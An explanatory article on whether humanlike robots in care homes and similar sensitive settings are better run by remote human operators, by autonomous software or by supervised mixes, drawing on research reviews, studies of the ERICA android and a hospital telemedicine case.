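# Remote operation or autonomy for humanlike robots in sensitive interactions

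## Who controls a humanlike robot: remote operation, autonomy and the forms between

A humanlike robot has a recognisably human body, face or manner. Such robots range from simple humanoids with a head and two arms to androids with synthetic skin and hair. In remote operation, also called teleoperation, a person elsewhere perceives through the robot and decides its speech or movement in real time. In autonomy, the robot's software senses, decides and acts without a person choosing each action. Supervised autonomy falls between the two, with the software acting or proposing actions while a person can approve, correct or stop them. The choice between these forms matters most in sensitive interactions, meaning encounters in which a mistake could seriously harm someone's body, dignity, privacy or emotional state.

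In a hypothetical care home with 40 residents, two humanlike robots converse, fetch things and help people stand. One morning a resident tells a robot that she slept badly and asks whether her daughter is coming today. The robot turns its head towards her and answers. A visitor in the doorway could not tell whether the words came from a nurse in the next building, a contractor abroad, a language model, or a programmer who wrote the line two years ago. A robot like this rarely has a single controller, because control has several parts and different people or programs can handle each one.

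### Sensing, deciding and acting

Sensing means taking in what is happening, such as the resident's words, her face or the position of a cup. Deciding means choosing what to say or do about it. Acting means carrying out that choice through a loudspeaker, a face, arms, wheels or legs. Either a person or software can perform each function.

A definition that researchers still use rests on the same division. In *Toward a framework for levels of robot autonomy in human-robot interaction*, Beer, Fisk and Rogers (2014) defined robot autonomy as the extent to which a robot can sense its surroundings, plan from what it senses and act on those surroundings to reach a task-specific goal without outside control. Autonomy in this sense is a matter of degree, and they arranged it in levels from teleoperation to full autonomy.

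When the resident asks her question under remote operation, the robot's microphone and camera carry her voice and face to an operator, the person who drives or supervises the robot from a distance. The operator hears that she is tired, perhaps checks the visitors' book, decides what to tell her, and speaks or types it. The robot supplies the voice and turns its head. Under autonomy, software turns her speech into text, selects or composes a reply and speaks it, and nobody else needs to hear the exchange. Supervised autonomy could mean that the software drafts a reply and waits for the operator to approve it, or that it replies at once and the operator can break in. A buyer could easily confuse these arrangements. Waiting for approval delays every sentence. Replying at once is quicker, but the resident will already have heard "your daughter isn't coming" by the time the operator objects.

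Fetching a cup of tea involves many more decisions, most of them small. Someone or something has to find the cup, plan a route around a walking frame, choose a grip, lift without spilling, and pass the cup to a hand that may shake. An operator with full control makes these choices while looking through the robot's cameras and moving its arms by moving their own. Under supervised autonomy, the operator might point at the cup on a screen, let the software plan the reach, and step in for the handover. The moment an operator assumes control from the software is called a takeover. The software can also send a help request, a signal for the operator to make a decision or take over. An autonomous robot needs only a request such as "could you bring me my tea".

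*Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* describes a working system for much the same errand, but here the person who wants the drink also operates the robot. At the lowest level of automation, users steer the robot and select objects with their eyes, and trigger each action with brain activity recorded by scalp electrodes. One level up, they choose a landmark in the kitchen and the robot drives there by itself. At the highest level, they convey only which item they want, and the robot does the navigating and handling. The person chooses the goal at every level. Even this system's "full automation" automates only how the goal is achieved, which is also how most robotics researchers use the word.

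Many research papers on robots do not say what they mean by "autonomy". Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed 500 papers with some form of the word in the title, abstract or keywords. In 238 of them the word was only a label, as in "autonomous robot", and only 98 defined it explicitly. Without a shared definition, results can be hard to compare. Kim and colleagues cite one study in which more autonomy raised people's trust in a robot and another in which it lowered trust. They think the first measured how little a human intervened and the second how much cognitive ability the robot had.

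They also reject the idea that human and robot involvement add up to a fixed total, so that 90% of one implies 10% of the other. A teleoperated robot keeps its operator busy while showing almost no initiative, but a drone swarm can show a great deal of initiative and still keep its operator busy. Supervised autonomy in the care home could easily resemble the swarm, with software composing every reply and an operator reading every one, so it may not save labour even if a supplier presents it as a way to do so.

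### What the equipment does

The engineer Thomas Sheridan described teleoperation as "direct and continuous control". In *Teleoperation and Beyond for Assistive Humanoid Robots*, Goodrich, Crandall and Barakova build on his phrase to describe the particular demands of operating a humanoid. The operator works through a channel with delay and limited capacity, and the robot's behaviour must be physically, emotionally and socially appropriate as well as right for the task.

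Holding a conversation through a robot may require only a camera, two microphones, a loudspeaker and a keyboard. Controlling its whole body requires more equipment. *Teleoperation of Humanoid Robots* (Darvish, Penco and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual process, which begins with measuring the operator's movements. A motion-capture suit does this with small inertial sensors on the limbs. These are accurate and keep working when one limb hides another, but magnetic fields and slipping can cause errors. Cameras can also track the operator's body, but not an arm that is hidden from view. An exoskeleton, a jointed frame that the operator wears, measures the angles of its own joints. Software then maps the measured motion onto a robot whose proportions differ from the operator's, a step called retargeting. The result travels over a network to the robot, where a controller turns it into commands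 for each joint.

The operator also needs information back from the robot. A headset can show the view from the robot's cameras, and a glove or exoskeleton can convey some sense of touch. In what Darvish and colleagues call bilateral teleoperation, the operator's movements drive the robot and the operator feels forces acting on it.

This chain requires software even under remote operation, because no operator could command every motor of a humanoid at once. The operator decides where the hand should go, and software works out how to move the motors. The chain also introduces latency, the delay between an event and the response to it. Networks lose packets and run slow, and Goodrich and colleagues warn that even small delays can make a controlled system unstable and cause it to oscillate. In the care home, an operator steadying a standing resident by feel may push too long and then pull back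 too hard because the feedback arrives late.

Autonomous robots currently handle speech in three steps: recognition software turns sound into text, a language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce more of it) composes a reply, and a synthesiser speaks it. For movement, many robots still use separate modules to detect objects, plan routes and compute grips. A newer approach uses vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction in words directly into movements. Developers commonly train these models on recordings of people operating robots, so operators supply data for software that may replace them.

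However, a robot needs none of this to count as autonomous; one that recites a fixed script without human help also qualifies. *Gaze-supported Large Language Model Framework for Bi-directional Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) compared scripted and language-model control of a robot that gave people spoken instructions and pointed at objects. A standard usability questionnaire showed no significant overall difference, but ratings of perceived confidence were higher with the language model (5.6 on average, against 4.4). Participants complained that the scripted robot repeated itself, and that the robot with the language model was slow to react and sometimes answered inappropriately. They also found the sessions too short, so the usability result is poor guidance for weeks of daily use. The complaints are more informative, because they show that delays are not unique to remote operation and that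 two robots labelled "autonomous" can fail in quite different ways.

### Open operators and hidden ones

Users can know that a person is operating a robot remotely. *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics* (Maure and Bruno, 2025) describes a field trial in which a caregiver visited elderly people at home every day through a robot that showed the caregiver's face on its screen. The elderly people knew whom they were talking to. Some makers of home robots also openly offer human operators for chores that the software cannot do yet.

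Most engineers have justified using human operators by pointing to the limits of software, a reason that weakens as software improves. Goodrich and colleagues give other reasons that do not depend on those limits. In therapy for autistic children, the aim is usually to improve the child's relationships with other people, so a therapist may want to control the robot directly and use it to draw the child towards a human. In elder care, a human operator keeps a morally accountable person in the encounter. Some operators prefer direct control, although the evidence on that is mixed.

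Remote operation can also be hidden. In a Wizard of Oz study, a concealed person controls a robot that participants believe to be autonomous. This lets researchers test a design before its software exists. Much of what researchers know about how people respond to capable robots comes from these studies. Concealing the operator deceives participants, which is an ethical problem, and it also creates a problem for the evidence.

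Suppose residents of the invented home feel less lonely after chatting with a robot whose replies secretly come from a nurse. This would show that a nurse's replies can comfort people who think they are talking to a machine, but not that software could do the same, because the nurse made out slurred speech, noticed a change of mood and knew when to keep quiet. The result also might not hold for open remote operation, where residents know a person is replying, since they may have talked partly because they believed no person was listening.

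*Wizard of Oz studies in HRI* (Riek, 2012) reviewed 54 human-robot interaction (HRI) experiments, published between 2001 and 2011, in which a hidden operator, or "wizard", controlled at least part of the robot's behaviour. The wizard handled verbal processing in 72.2% of them. Researchers restricted what the wizard could make the robot do in 90.7% of the experiments, but restricted what the wizard could recognise in only 11%. The typical robot therefore had a machine's limited set of actions but a person's ability to recognise and judge what was happening. Only 3.7% of the experiments reported measured wizard error and 5.4% reported wizard training, so readers mostly cannot tell how skilled the operator was. Reporting may well have improved since 2011, but a hidden operator's success is still only evidence of how people react to a certain quality of behaviour. Someone still has to show that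 a given piece of software reaches that quality.

### How autonomous the robots in research have been

Maure and Bruno reviewed 70 recent studies of socially assistive robots, chosen from 1,138 search results, to find out who did the sensing and acting. These robots help people mainly through interaction, such as coaching exercise, teaching or keeping company. For each study, Maure and Bruno recorded whether a human or the robot system handled vision, hearing and touch, and which of them decided the robot's movement, speech, facial expression, lights and display. They classed a robot as fully autonomous if the robot system handled all the functions in use, non-autonomous if a human handled them all, and semi-autonomous if there was any mixture.

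| Class of robot | Share of the 70 studies |
|---|---|
| Fully autonomous | 68.6% |
| Semi-autonomous | 17.1% |
| Non-autonomous | 14.3% |

Maure and Bruno acknowledge that the review's search terms favoured autonomous systems by requiring "machine learning" or "artificial intelligence". The top line is therefore not evidence that software had mastered social interaction by the time of the review. They add that an earlier review by Elbeleidy, Mott and Williams, which did not use that filter, also found fully autonomous robots to be the most common kind, so the ranking is probably right, though the exact share may not be.

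The definition of full autonomy is a bigger worry, because it included handcrafted behaviour and scripted speech that ignored whatever the user did. In 43.4% of the studies in which the robot spoke or made sounds, it did not use hearing. Where software responded to users, it usually selected prepared lines based on what they said or pressed. Maure and Bruno found no study in which software held an open-ended conversation, but their search ended in July 2023, too early for most work with language models.

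If either the robot or an operator could perform a function, Maure and Bruno assigned it to the robot, since the human was optional. A robot that normally runs itself while an operator stands ready to take over would therefore count as fully autonomous, so the coding also hides the arrangement that a care home might most want to know about. Maure and Bruno state that control which shifts back and forth during an interaction was outside their scope.

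In the review, robots were fully autonomous in 82.6% of laboratory studies but in 62.2% of studies in schools, homes, shops and similar places. Maure and Bruno suggest that noisy, unpredictable surroundings lead researchers to fall back on human help. This is plausible, and it fits their finding that humans did the listening for the robot in 8.7% of laboratory studies and 21.6% of real-world ones. However, their statistical test showed no significant association between setting and level of autonomy (p = 0.237), and with so few studies the difference could be due to chance.

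The evidence for care homes is limited in other ways too. Elderly people took part in 11.4% of the studies. More than two thirds of the interventions lasted a single session, and none lasted over a year. Of the 22 studies with some human control, researchers operated the robot in nine, users in eight, and professionals such as caregivers or hotel staff in only five. Care home managers therefore have very little evidence of how a trained care worker would perform at the controls during routine work.

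Research with language models has since filled part of the gap in the literature on open-ended conversation by robots. In a July 2025 search, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026, *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction*) found 86 studies that combined a language model with a physical or realistically simulated robot and tested it with users. They call the field "largely exploratory" and report that set-ups and measures vary widely between studies. This variation makes the results hard to combine.

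### Reliability, social competence and oversight

Judging which form of control serves people better requires criteria that apply equally to a human operator and to software, not a count of robots at each level of autonomy. Three criteria cover most of the important considerations.

Reliability is how consistently an act is done correctly and how serious the failures are. Dropped connections, tired operators and misheard words all reduce it. Social competence is how well speech and movement suit the person and the moment, for instance whether the answer about the daughter takes into account that the resident slept badly and sounds anxious. A system can have one without the other, as when a fixed script is very reliable but socially inept, or when a poor network makes a socially skilled operator unreliable.

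Oversight is whether a responsible person can see what the robot is doing, understand it, and correct or stop it in time. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, an article on robots in medical care, recommends reporting oversight separately from technical ability. Its list covers who sets the goals, who approves high-risk actions, who can override the system and who remains accountable, since a single autonomy label hides such differences. Remote operation does not guarantee good oversight. An operator working alone at night can also misjudge a resident, so the home needs to know who would notice the mistake.

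## Deciding which parts of an interaction are sensitive

One visit by a care-home robot might include a greeting, some talk about the resident's childhood, a reminder about tablets and a steady arm as she gets out of her chair. Each of these is an act, meaning a part of the interaction that can have its own form of control. If the home chose one form of control for the whole visit, it would either pay an operator to handle the greeting or leave nobody watching while she stands up. A new act begins wherever a new kind of mistake becomes possible. For example, a robot that greets the resident can get her name wrong, but when it starts to remind her about tablets, it could also cause her to take a double dose.

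### Grading an act

Robotics researchers usually call this "criticality". *How does peoples' perception of control depend on the criticality* (Chanseau, Dautenhahn and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to Yanco and Drury, who counted a task as critical if failure affects a human life. The paper points out that this definition gives no way to measure a failure or its consequences. In an earlier survey by Chanseau's group, people mostly gave high criticality ratings to tasks whose mistakes are hard to undo, including cooking rice with too much water.

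The home should therefore grade how reversible a harm is as well as how severe. A robot can correct a wrong name, but it cannot take back the news of a death. The home also needs to judge whether the person can understand what is happening, refuse it or leave. A resident who cannot walk can end a conversation only by asking, and the robot's body may make refusing harder. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which people found robots more persuasive than computers, and healthcare research in which people followed a robot's instructions more readily than a tablet's. The evidence on trust is more mixed.

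Physical contact needs its own grade because a robot that can move a person's body can also injure it. The intimacy of the information needs a separate grade because it can be high even without physical contact. The last criterion is how quickly someone would notice an error. People would usually notice a dropped cup right away, but a resident with poor memory may never discover that the robot wrongly told her she had taken her tablets.

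It is safer to use the worst serious rating as the overall grade, and to raise it further if errors would stay hidden. Averaging the ratings would be a mistake because five harmless ones could hide one that represents a broken hip. The table grades six acts in the invented care home this way. The grades are illustrative judgements about a typical resident, and the home would have to revise them for anyone with dementia, deafness or a recent bereavement.

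| Act | Severity of a mistake | Reversible? | Can the resident understand, refuse or leave? | Physical contact | Intimacy of information | When would someone notice an error? | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting | Low: wrong name | Yes | Usually | None | Low | At once | Low |
| Reminiscing | Moderate: distress | Mostly | Usually | None | Moderate | Within minutes, if someone is listening | Moderate |
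| Reminding about medicine | High: missed or double dose | Sometimes | Depends on memory | None | Moderate | Hours or days later | High |
| Helping someone stand | High: a fall | Often not | Can refuse beforehand, but not easily halfway up | Direct | Low | At once, perhaps too late | High |
| Hearing an allegation of abuse | Very high: the abuse continues | Often not | May depend on the abuser for care | None | Very high | Perhaps never | Very high |
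| Telling someone of a death | High: lasting hurt | No | Cannot unhear it | None | High | At once, by the person hurt | Very high |

Noticing an error quickly helps only if there is time to act on it. A fall takes about a second, so a supervisor who sees it begin may only be able to call for help. A wrong medication reminder leaves more time to intervene, if someone checks the tablets.

The medicine row covers only the reminder. Choosing a drug or helping someone swallow it would need separate rows, and older people seem to make the same distinction. Lee, Yeung and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of assistance preferences of older adults with different functional dependence levels*, asked 385 people in Hong Kong to imagine a robot as capable as a human and say who should help with each of 48 tasks. At every level of dependence, they leaned towards a robot for medicine reminders and towards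 a human for help with deciding what to take and taking it.

"Physical help" is too broad a category as well. In *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026), health-care workers expected robots that help patients into bed to perform less well than robots that deliver supplies. They also judged the bed robots less favourably on ethical grounds than robots that assist with mobility. Their general attitudes towards using the robots did not differ consistently, so the finding supports grading the sensitivity of these acts separately but does not establish how sensitive each one is.

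### How a conversation changes grade

Suppose a resident reminiscing with the robot says, "We went dancing every Saturday, and I still could if the night man didn't twist my arm when he turns me." The memory turns into an allegation of abuse mid-sentence, so a form of control that suited the reminiscing is no longer suitable.

This can happen because the resident chooses the topic. The home decides when the robot offers an arm, and can require an operator to be ready beforehand, but it doesn't decide when a resident will disclose something. Andriella and colleagues separate closed-domain interactions, which stay within a set task or topic, from open-domain ones, and reminiscing is one of the most open kinds of conversation. Some residents may also tell a machine things they would keep from staff.

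One response is to keep the robot's conversation shallow. In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025), a relative wanted the robot to stick to trivial subjects to avoid offending or hurting anyone, and participants worried particularly about personal talk in hallways. But a resident can still raise a serious subject with a robot restricted in this way. If she alleges abuse and the robot answers with a cheerful question about dance music, she may believe that she has reported the abuse when nobody has heard her. Open conversation therefore needs a grade for its usual content and a prepared response for the worst thing it could plausibly turn into. In this case, the robot might stop asking questions, avoid promising secrecy and get a trained person quickly.

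### What people want to decide for themselves

A high grade shows that an act needs care but not who should control it, as Chanseau and colleagues found when they tested the two together. They invited 50 people aged 19 to 80 to the University of Hertfordshire's Robot House, an ordinary British home fitted with sensors. The robot, Sunflower, had a wheeled base, a head, a tray and a tablet, so it was not humanlike. Each participant did four tasks with the robot twice, once letting it make the decisions and once making the decisions themselves.

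| Task | Robot decides | Participant decides | Preferred the robot to decide | Preferred to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking a doctor's appointment | Picks the time | Chooses from the times on offer | 12% | 84% |
| Building a Lego figure | Shows the next step when it judges the last one finished | Asks for the next step | 20% | 78% |
| Dancing | Makes a different move | Has the robot copy each move | 26% | 48% |
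| Carrying biscuits | Goes to the living room by itself | Steers it there with spoken commands | 78% | 18% |

Most of the remaining participants were undecided. One passage of the paper reverses the biscuit result, but the abstract, detailed results and conclusion agree with the figures above.

Participants rated the appointment and the biscuits as equally critical, with a median of 4 out of 5 for each. The biscuits were for guests who were on their way, and broken ones could not be repaired. Despite the equal ratings, people wanted opposite kinds of control for the two tasks, and Chanseau and colleagues found no significant correlation between how critical someone rated a task and which version they preferred. With the biscuits, most people preferred to let the robot go by itself, even though they felt more in control when steering it.

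Many participants said they wanted the final choice of appointment, and some felt "infantilised" when the robot made it. Sunflower took the first free slot in the diary, so anyone who wanted to keep that day clear would have had to mark it in advance. An appointment also commits a person's time, so choosing one is a decision about their life, even if the robot picks a convenient hour. With the biscuits, participants had already decided what they wanted and could watch the robot do it. Several said directing every turn was not worth the effort.

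The biscuit result also partly reflects poor steering. The experimenter relayed the spoken commands, which added a delay, and Sunflower's navigation software sometimes took a different route from the one the participant requested. Better steering controls might have narrowed the gap. The university's ethics committee had ruled out dangerous tasks, so the study cannot show how people would feel about an autonomous robot lifting them from a chair.

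A later survey did find that people want more control as risk rises. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, described household situations to 21 American adults under 35, whose preference for robots that kept them in control was stronger for tasks such as making a snack for a child with allergies. The sample was small and young, and nobody had to steer a robot, which may be why control appealed to them more than it did to people in the Robot House.

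The survey's finding about control is more useful for this choice. Yang and colleagues asked how much sense of agency, or feeling of control over actions and their consequences, each kind of robot would give its user. Involving a third party, as manufacturer or remote operator, lowered the rating by about 2.0 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.9 for autonomous action. Ratings for a robot driven by a professional operator and a fully autonomous one did not differ significantly. A resident who resents software choosing her appointment may well resent a remote operator choosing it too, so the home can leave the decision to her even if it grades the appointment as low risk.

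### Whether any robot should perform the act

Before choosing between an operator and software, the home has to decide whether a robot should be involved at all. *Granny and the robots* (Sharkey and Sharkey, 2012) raises two objections to robots that assist with daily care, the first of which is the loss of human contact. Feeding or lifting someone is also an occasion for talk and attention, and some residents have few others. The paper cites a five-year study of 823 older people in Chicago in which lonelier people were more likely to develop Alzheimer's disease. This association does not show that robots cause dementia, but it is a reason to treat lost contact as a possible harm to health as well as a sad side effect.

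Their second objection is that a robot may make people feel like objects for others to push and lift. A remote operator does not remove this danger, because an operator with a queue of residents could use the robot to move each of them as impersonally as any program would, and with less chance of seeing them wince.

Sparrow and Sparrow (2006) go further in *In the Hands of Machines*, predicting that economic pressure would reduce human contact even if robots could do some of the work well. They also consider it unethical to try to replace genuine social interaction with a robot's imitation of it. Whether the prediction holds depends on how a care home uses the time robots save, which managers can commit to and inspectors can check. The ethical claim is harder to answer with evidence, because it would still apply if every resident were content. It applies most strongly to acts that matter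 mainly because of the relationship, such as comforting someone after a death, and much less to fetching a cup.

Human carers can also fail to protect a patient's dignity. Sharkey and Sharkey cite a British parliamentary report in which a woman describes her husband asking for a urine bottle in hospital for an hour and a half. When she complained, the nurse told her that they would have changed the sheets. A robotic wheelchair that took him to the toilet on request would have spared him this, and Sharkey and Sharkey accept that some people might prefer a machine's help with using the toilet or bathing.

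In *Does Humanness Matter?*, Mihailov and Wangmo (2025) drew on interviews with 67 older people and caregivers in Switzerland about Pepper, a talking social robot. One older woman said she would rather have a robot bathe her than have a succession of different carers see her undressed. Mihailov and Wangmo argue that a machine's inability to judge can protect dignity in such moments, and reject the view that human contact is always better. ARIIA, an Australian aged-care organisation, similarly reports in a research summary that older people considered a robotic shower more private than a carer's help, though they had safety concerns.

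This preference is a poor argument for remote operation. If a resident wants a robot in the bathroom because nobody will see her, an operator watching through its camera removes that reason. In a reader poll reported in Robohub's *Balance of privacy and control key to acceptance of robot bath assistants*, almost half of the respondents wanted a bathing robot to work without human supervision. Robotics website readers who answer a poll are not typical care-home residents, but the poll shows that some people see supervision itself as a drawback.

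Preferences may also depend on how much human help is available. Lee and colleagues found that independent older people wanted humans for all personal care, while those who already depended on help leaned towards robots for tasks such as bathing and brushing teeth. They suspect that the dependent group lacked enough human help. The University of Oxford's *Men more willing than women to accept robot care in old age* similarly reports that people in Europe were generally more comfortable with robot care where spending on support for older people was lower. A family caregiver in Mihailov and Wangmo's study also imagined people being glad of a robot "instead of no care at all".

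Help from a robot now may be better than help from a carer in an hour, especially for someone who needs the toilet, but accepting it then does not show that the person prefers machines. The home should therefore ask each resident whether she would choose the robot if a carer were equally available, and whether she would choose it over waiting. If only the second answer is yes, the robot is a stopgap and the home still has a staffing problem.

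Neither answer will hold for everyone. In *Attitudes of Arab Family Caregivers in Israel Toward Robot-Delivered Care*, all the interviewees opposed using robots to care for their relatives. In *A field study to explore user experiences with socially assistive robots*, some older people felt ashamed to have a robot at home because it might mark them as needing care, so a robot can cause embarrassment as well as prevent it. Opinions may also change with experience. Several of the Swiss interviewees thought of Pepper as cold, but many of the older people in *Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance* (2026) spoke approvingly of the "bodily warmth" that came from waste heat in their humanoid guide's motors.

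### A human in control, and the wrong act

In March 2019, Ernest Quintana, aged 78, was struggling to breathe in an intensive-care room at the Kaiser Permanente hospital in Fremont, California, when a machine rolled in. It was a mobile base with a screen, not a humanlike robot. A doctor on a video call told him that he had no working lung left and might not get home. Quintana died the next day, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Robot tells California man he’s dying; hospital defends telemedicine*.

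The conversation went badly even though a qualified human chose every word and nobody disguised that fact. Quintana's granddaughter, Annalisia Wilharm, was the only relative with him and expected a routine round. He was hard of hearing in one ear, and the machine could not get to the other side of the bed, so she had to repeat the doctor's words to him, in effect breaking the news herself. His daughter had just left his bedside, as CBS News reported in *Bereaved Family Upset Kaiser Used Robot To Tell Father He Would Die*. A nurse was in the room but stayed silent, according to a CNN report relayed by MPR News (2019) in *In telling man he would soon die, technology overwhelms humanity*.

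The hospital said that it regretted falling short of the patient's expectations, but defended the technology. It said that the call was a follow-up to earlier visits by doctors and had not delivered the initial diagnosis. The family already knew that he was dying of lung disease, but not that he had only days left. His daughter said that a human being should have told him that in person.

Staff could have avoided some of what went wrong by warning the family, waiting for the daughter, finding a better loudspeaker or asking the nurse to speak. Those changes might have made the call acceptable to another family, though perhaps not to this one. Steve Pantilat, who led palliative medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, did not know the details of the case, but told reporters that video meetings can be warm and intimate, that some relatives live too far away to visit, and that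 doctors can lack compassion in person too. In the invented home, a resident might rather hear of a death from her daughter abroad, on a robot's screen, than from a member of staff she barely knows, and staff can ask her about this before anyone is dying.

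## Comparing operators and autonomous systems in conversation

A care home that lets a robot talk with residents still has to choose whether an operator or software composes the replies. Suppose a resident asks whether her daughter is coming today. A good listener would nod or murmur while she spoke, hear if her voice began to shake, answer soon after she stopped, remember that she had slept badly, and notice if the answer missed her point. Operators and software have different weaknesses in these tasks, so a single score for "conversation" would leave out most of what the home needs to know.

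### Where delays come from

In everyday conversation, the gap between speakers can be as short as 200 milliseconds, a figure cited in *Users and Wizards in Conversations* (Miniota, Torubarova and Pereira, 2026). That is too little time to think of an answer and start speaking, so people must begin preparing a reply while the other person is still talking. Speed may also affect what people are willing to say. *Do We Talk to Robots Like Therapists, and Do They Respond Accordingly?* (Chiang, Laban and Gunes, 2025) cites research in which quick murmurs of attention and replies within 250 milliseconds were most common just before a conversation turned to more personal subjects. This is only an association, but it is a reason to care about delays even if residents never complain about them.

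An operator's reply can be late because the network is slow, the controls are clumsy, or the operator needs to think. Speaking into a microphone adds little delay, but typing adds a lot. For the experiment in *AI or Human?*, Hriscu, Sanfeliu and Garrell (2025) programmed a delay of one second plus about 0.3 seconds per character so that software would reply at the pace of a typing operator. At that rate, a 40-character reply takes about 13 seconds.

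A robot using a language model takes time to recognize speech, compose a reply and synthesize it, and must first decide that the person has finished speaking. If the model runs on a distant server, the network adds a delay too. Deciding that someone has finished is hard because people pause in the middle of what they are saying. For *Analysis and Detection of Differences in Spoken User Behaviors*, Elmers, Inoue and colleagues (2024) split recordings of people talking to an android wherever there was a pause of at least 200 milliseconds. The listening sessions lasted five to eight minutes and averaged roughly 170 to 220 segments of user speech. Some of the pauses were real endings, but a robot that replied after every one would interrupt constantly. If it waited for a longer silence, it would be late in starting to compose its reply.

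### ERICA and 20 older listeners' subjects

Researchers took remotely operated androids to older people before software was good enough to compare with an operator. A field study in Denmark, for example, used an android called the Telenoid with older people.

In *An Attentive Listening System with Android ERICA*, Inoue, Lala and colleagues (2020) at Kyoto University compared autonomy with operator control in ERICA, an android with a lifelike face. They invited 20 Japanese people aged 70 to 90 to talk about a memorable journey and something delicious they had eaten recently. Each person talked with ERICA twice, once when it was autonomous and once when an operator controlled it, in random order. Each conversation lasted about seven minutes because the software became too repetitive in longer ones.

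This software predates language-model dialogue and is much simpler. While the person was talking, it used the pitch and loudness of their voice to predict, ten times a second, whether to murmur something like "mm-hm". When they stopped, it could repeat a key word or build a short question around it. It could also check what they had said against lists of positive and negative words and respond with "that is nice" or "that is hard". If none of these worked, it said "I see". After four seconds of silence, it asked a prepared question.

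The operators were women with acting experience who spoke into a microphone and imitated ERICA's synthetic voice. They had to use the same kinds of response as the software, but chose which to use and when. In a fuller report, *An Attentive Listening System for Autonomous Android ERICA*, Inoue, Lala and colleagues (2021) add that the operators controlled ERICA's nods, gaze and gestures with a game controller. The comparison therefore mainly tests judgement and timing, though a real human voice and better-chosen nods may have contributed to the operators' scores.

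Participants rated both versions from 1 to 7 on 19 statements. The last column below uses the stricter statistical threshold from the 2021 report.

| Statement | Autonomous | Operator | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's words were natural | 5.0 | 5.9 | Yes |
| It responded with good timing | 4.8 | 5.6 | Yes |
| It responded diligently | 5.5 | 5.8 | Yes |
| It reacted like a human | 4.4 | 5.2 | Yes |
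| I want to talk with it again | 4.6 | 5.4 | Yes |
| It was kind | 4.7 | 5.6 | Yes |
| It understood the talk | 5.0 | 5.9 | Yes |
| It showed empathy towards me | 5.1 | 5.8 | Yes |
| I was satisfied with the dialogue | 4.6 | 5.3 | Yes |
| The exchange was smooth | 4.6 | 5.3 | Yes |
| It showed interest | 5.2 | 5.8 | Borderline |
| It encouraged me to talk | 5.0 | 5.2 | No |
| It reacted often enough | 5.1 | 5.4 | No |
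| It was easy to talk with | 4.9 | 5.4 | No |
| It listened seriously | 5.6 | 6.0 | No |
| It listened with focus | 5.6 | 5.7 | No |
| It listened actively | 5.4 | 5.6 | No |
| It was good at taking turns | 4.5 | 4.8 | No |
| I think a human was operating it | 3.3 | 2.9 | No |

Inoue and colleagues concluded that the software matched the operators in basic listening skills but not in understanding or empathy. The evidence for the shortfall is stronger than the evidence for the match, because a test with 20 people can easily miss a real difference and the operators scored higher on every measure of quality. Their 0.5-point lead on being easy to talk with was not statistically significant, although their smaller 0.3-point lead on responding diligently was.

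Participants could not tell which version had an operator, and if anything were slightly more likely to suspect that the autonomous one did. Believing that a human is in control can change how people respond, but this is unlikely to explain why they rated the operators better. People talked about as much with either version, at 107.5 words a minute with the software and 112.0 with an operator, though they used more different words with an operator (32.6 a minute, against 29.0). Well-timed murmurs may be enough to keep someone talking, but the operators seem to have drawn out richer stories.

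Members of the research team also checked the software's responses one by one against a strict standard and judged 124 of 213 (58.2%) appropriate. These totals exclude the murmurs and plain "I see" replies that made up about nine-tenths of ERICA's utterances and fit almost any conversation. Most of the responses they rejected were tactless or beside the point, but not nonsensical. For example, when one participant mentioned that someone in his family got angry if he didn't eat while his food was hot, ERICA replied "That is bad" because "angry" was on its list of negative words.

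Speech recognition got about a third of the words wrong, and Inoue and colleagues traced 16 of the 38 badly chosen key words to such errors. In the other cases, the software recognized the words correctly but chose a poor one to repeat. When someone said that a black cat had been a great comfort, ERICA answered "A black cat?", but the researchers thought "How lovely" would have been better. The operators gave reactions of that kind 126 times, compared with 45 for the software, and repeated key words about half as often as the software did.

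In further conversations, the same operators could say whatever they liked. Participants' ratings hardly changed, and no difference was statistically significant. Most of the operators' advantage therefore seems to have come from choosing well between very simple responses. Speaking freely did let them ask some better questions, such as how a participant had felt when driving abroad. A current language model could easily produce that question, so ERICA's 2020 scores are a poor guide to what software can do now. They are more useful as a list of what to test, because a system can keep a resident talking much more easily than it can understand her.

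### How people talked back

Ratings depend on what people notice and are willing to report, but their speech may show differences they would not mention. Elmers and colleagues compared 109 operator-controlled and 100 autonomous listening sessions with ERICA, as well as 29 operator-controlled and 44 autonomous practice job interviews. In both conditions, users believed the robot was autonomous.

In the listening sessions, people spoke faster to an operator than to the autonomous system, at 6.56 Japanese characters a second against 6.04. They also laughed more, in 4.0% of speech segments against 2.4%, and stumbled over their words slightly less. The interviews showed a larger difference in how much users acted as listeners. They murmured in response in 17.1% of segments with an operator and 9.5% with the autonomous system, and laughed about five times as often with the operator.

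Most of these differences are small, and they are less certain than the statistics suggest because the analysis treated thousands of speech segments as independent when many came from the same person. The sessions also took place over several years and covered subjects as different as food and hardship during the COVID-19 pandemic. Still, the laughter and murmuring are consistent with the older participants' ratings, and they suggest that people behave more sociably with a robot that responds well, even when they do not know why it does.

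Elmers and colleagues hope that operators could eventually use such signals to decide when to step in. Their best model was 71% accurate at classifying, from a single segment, whether a user in a listening session was talking to an operator, but always guessing "operator" would have been 64% accurate. Another of their models, which was 70% accurate, relied mostly on loudness, pitch and speaking rate. Both models learned to distinguish operators from software, so their accuracy doesn't measure how well they could detect a conversation that is going badly.

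### What software misses when it cannot see

More recent comparisons have used language models. In *Human perception in social tasks*, Hriscu, Sanfeliu and Garrell Zulueta (2026) had people interact with a robot that was either autonomous or teleoperated. The robot performed two tasks, sometimes standing still and sometimes moving around. Operators did better when the task required spatial awareness and reasoning about context. People viewed the language-model robot more favourably when the task required quick access to broad and varied information.

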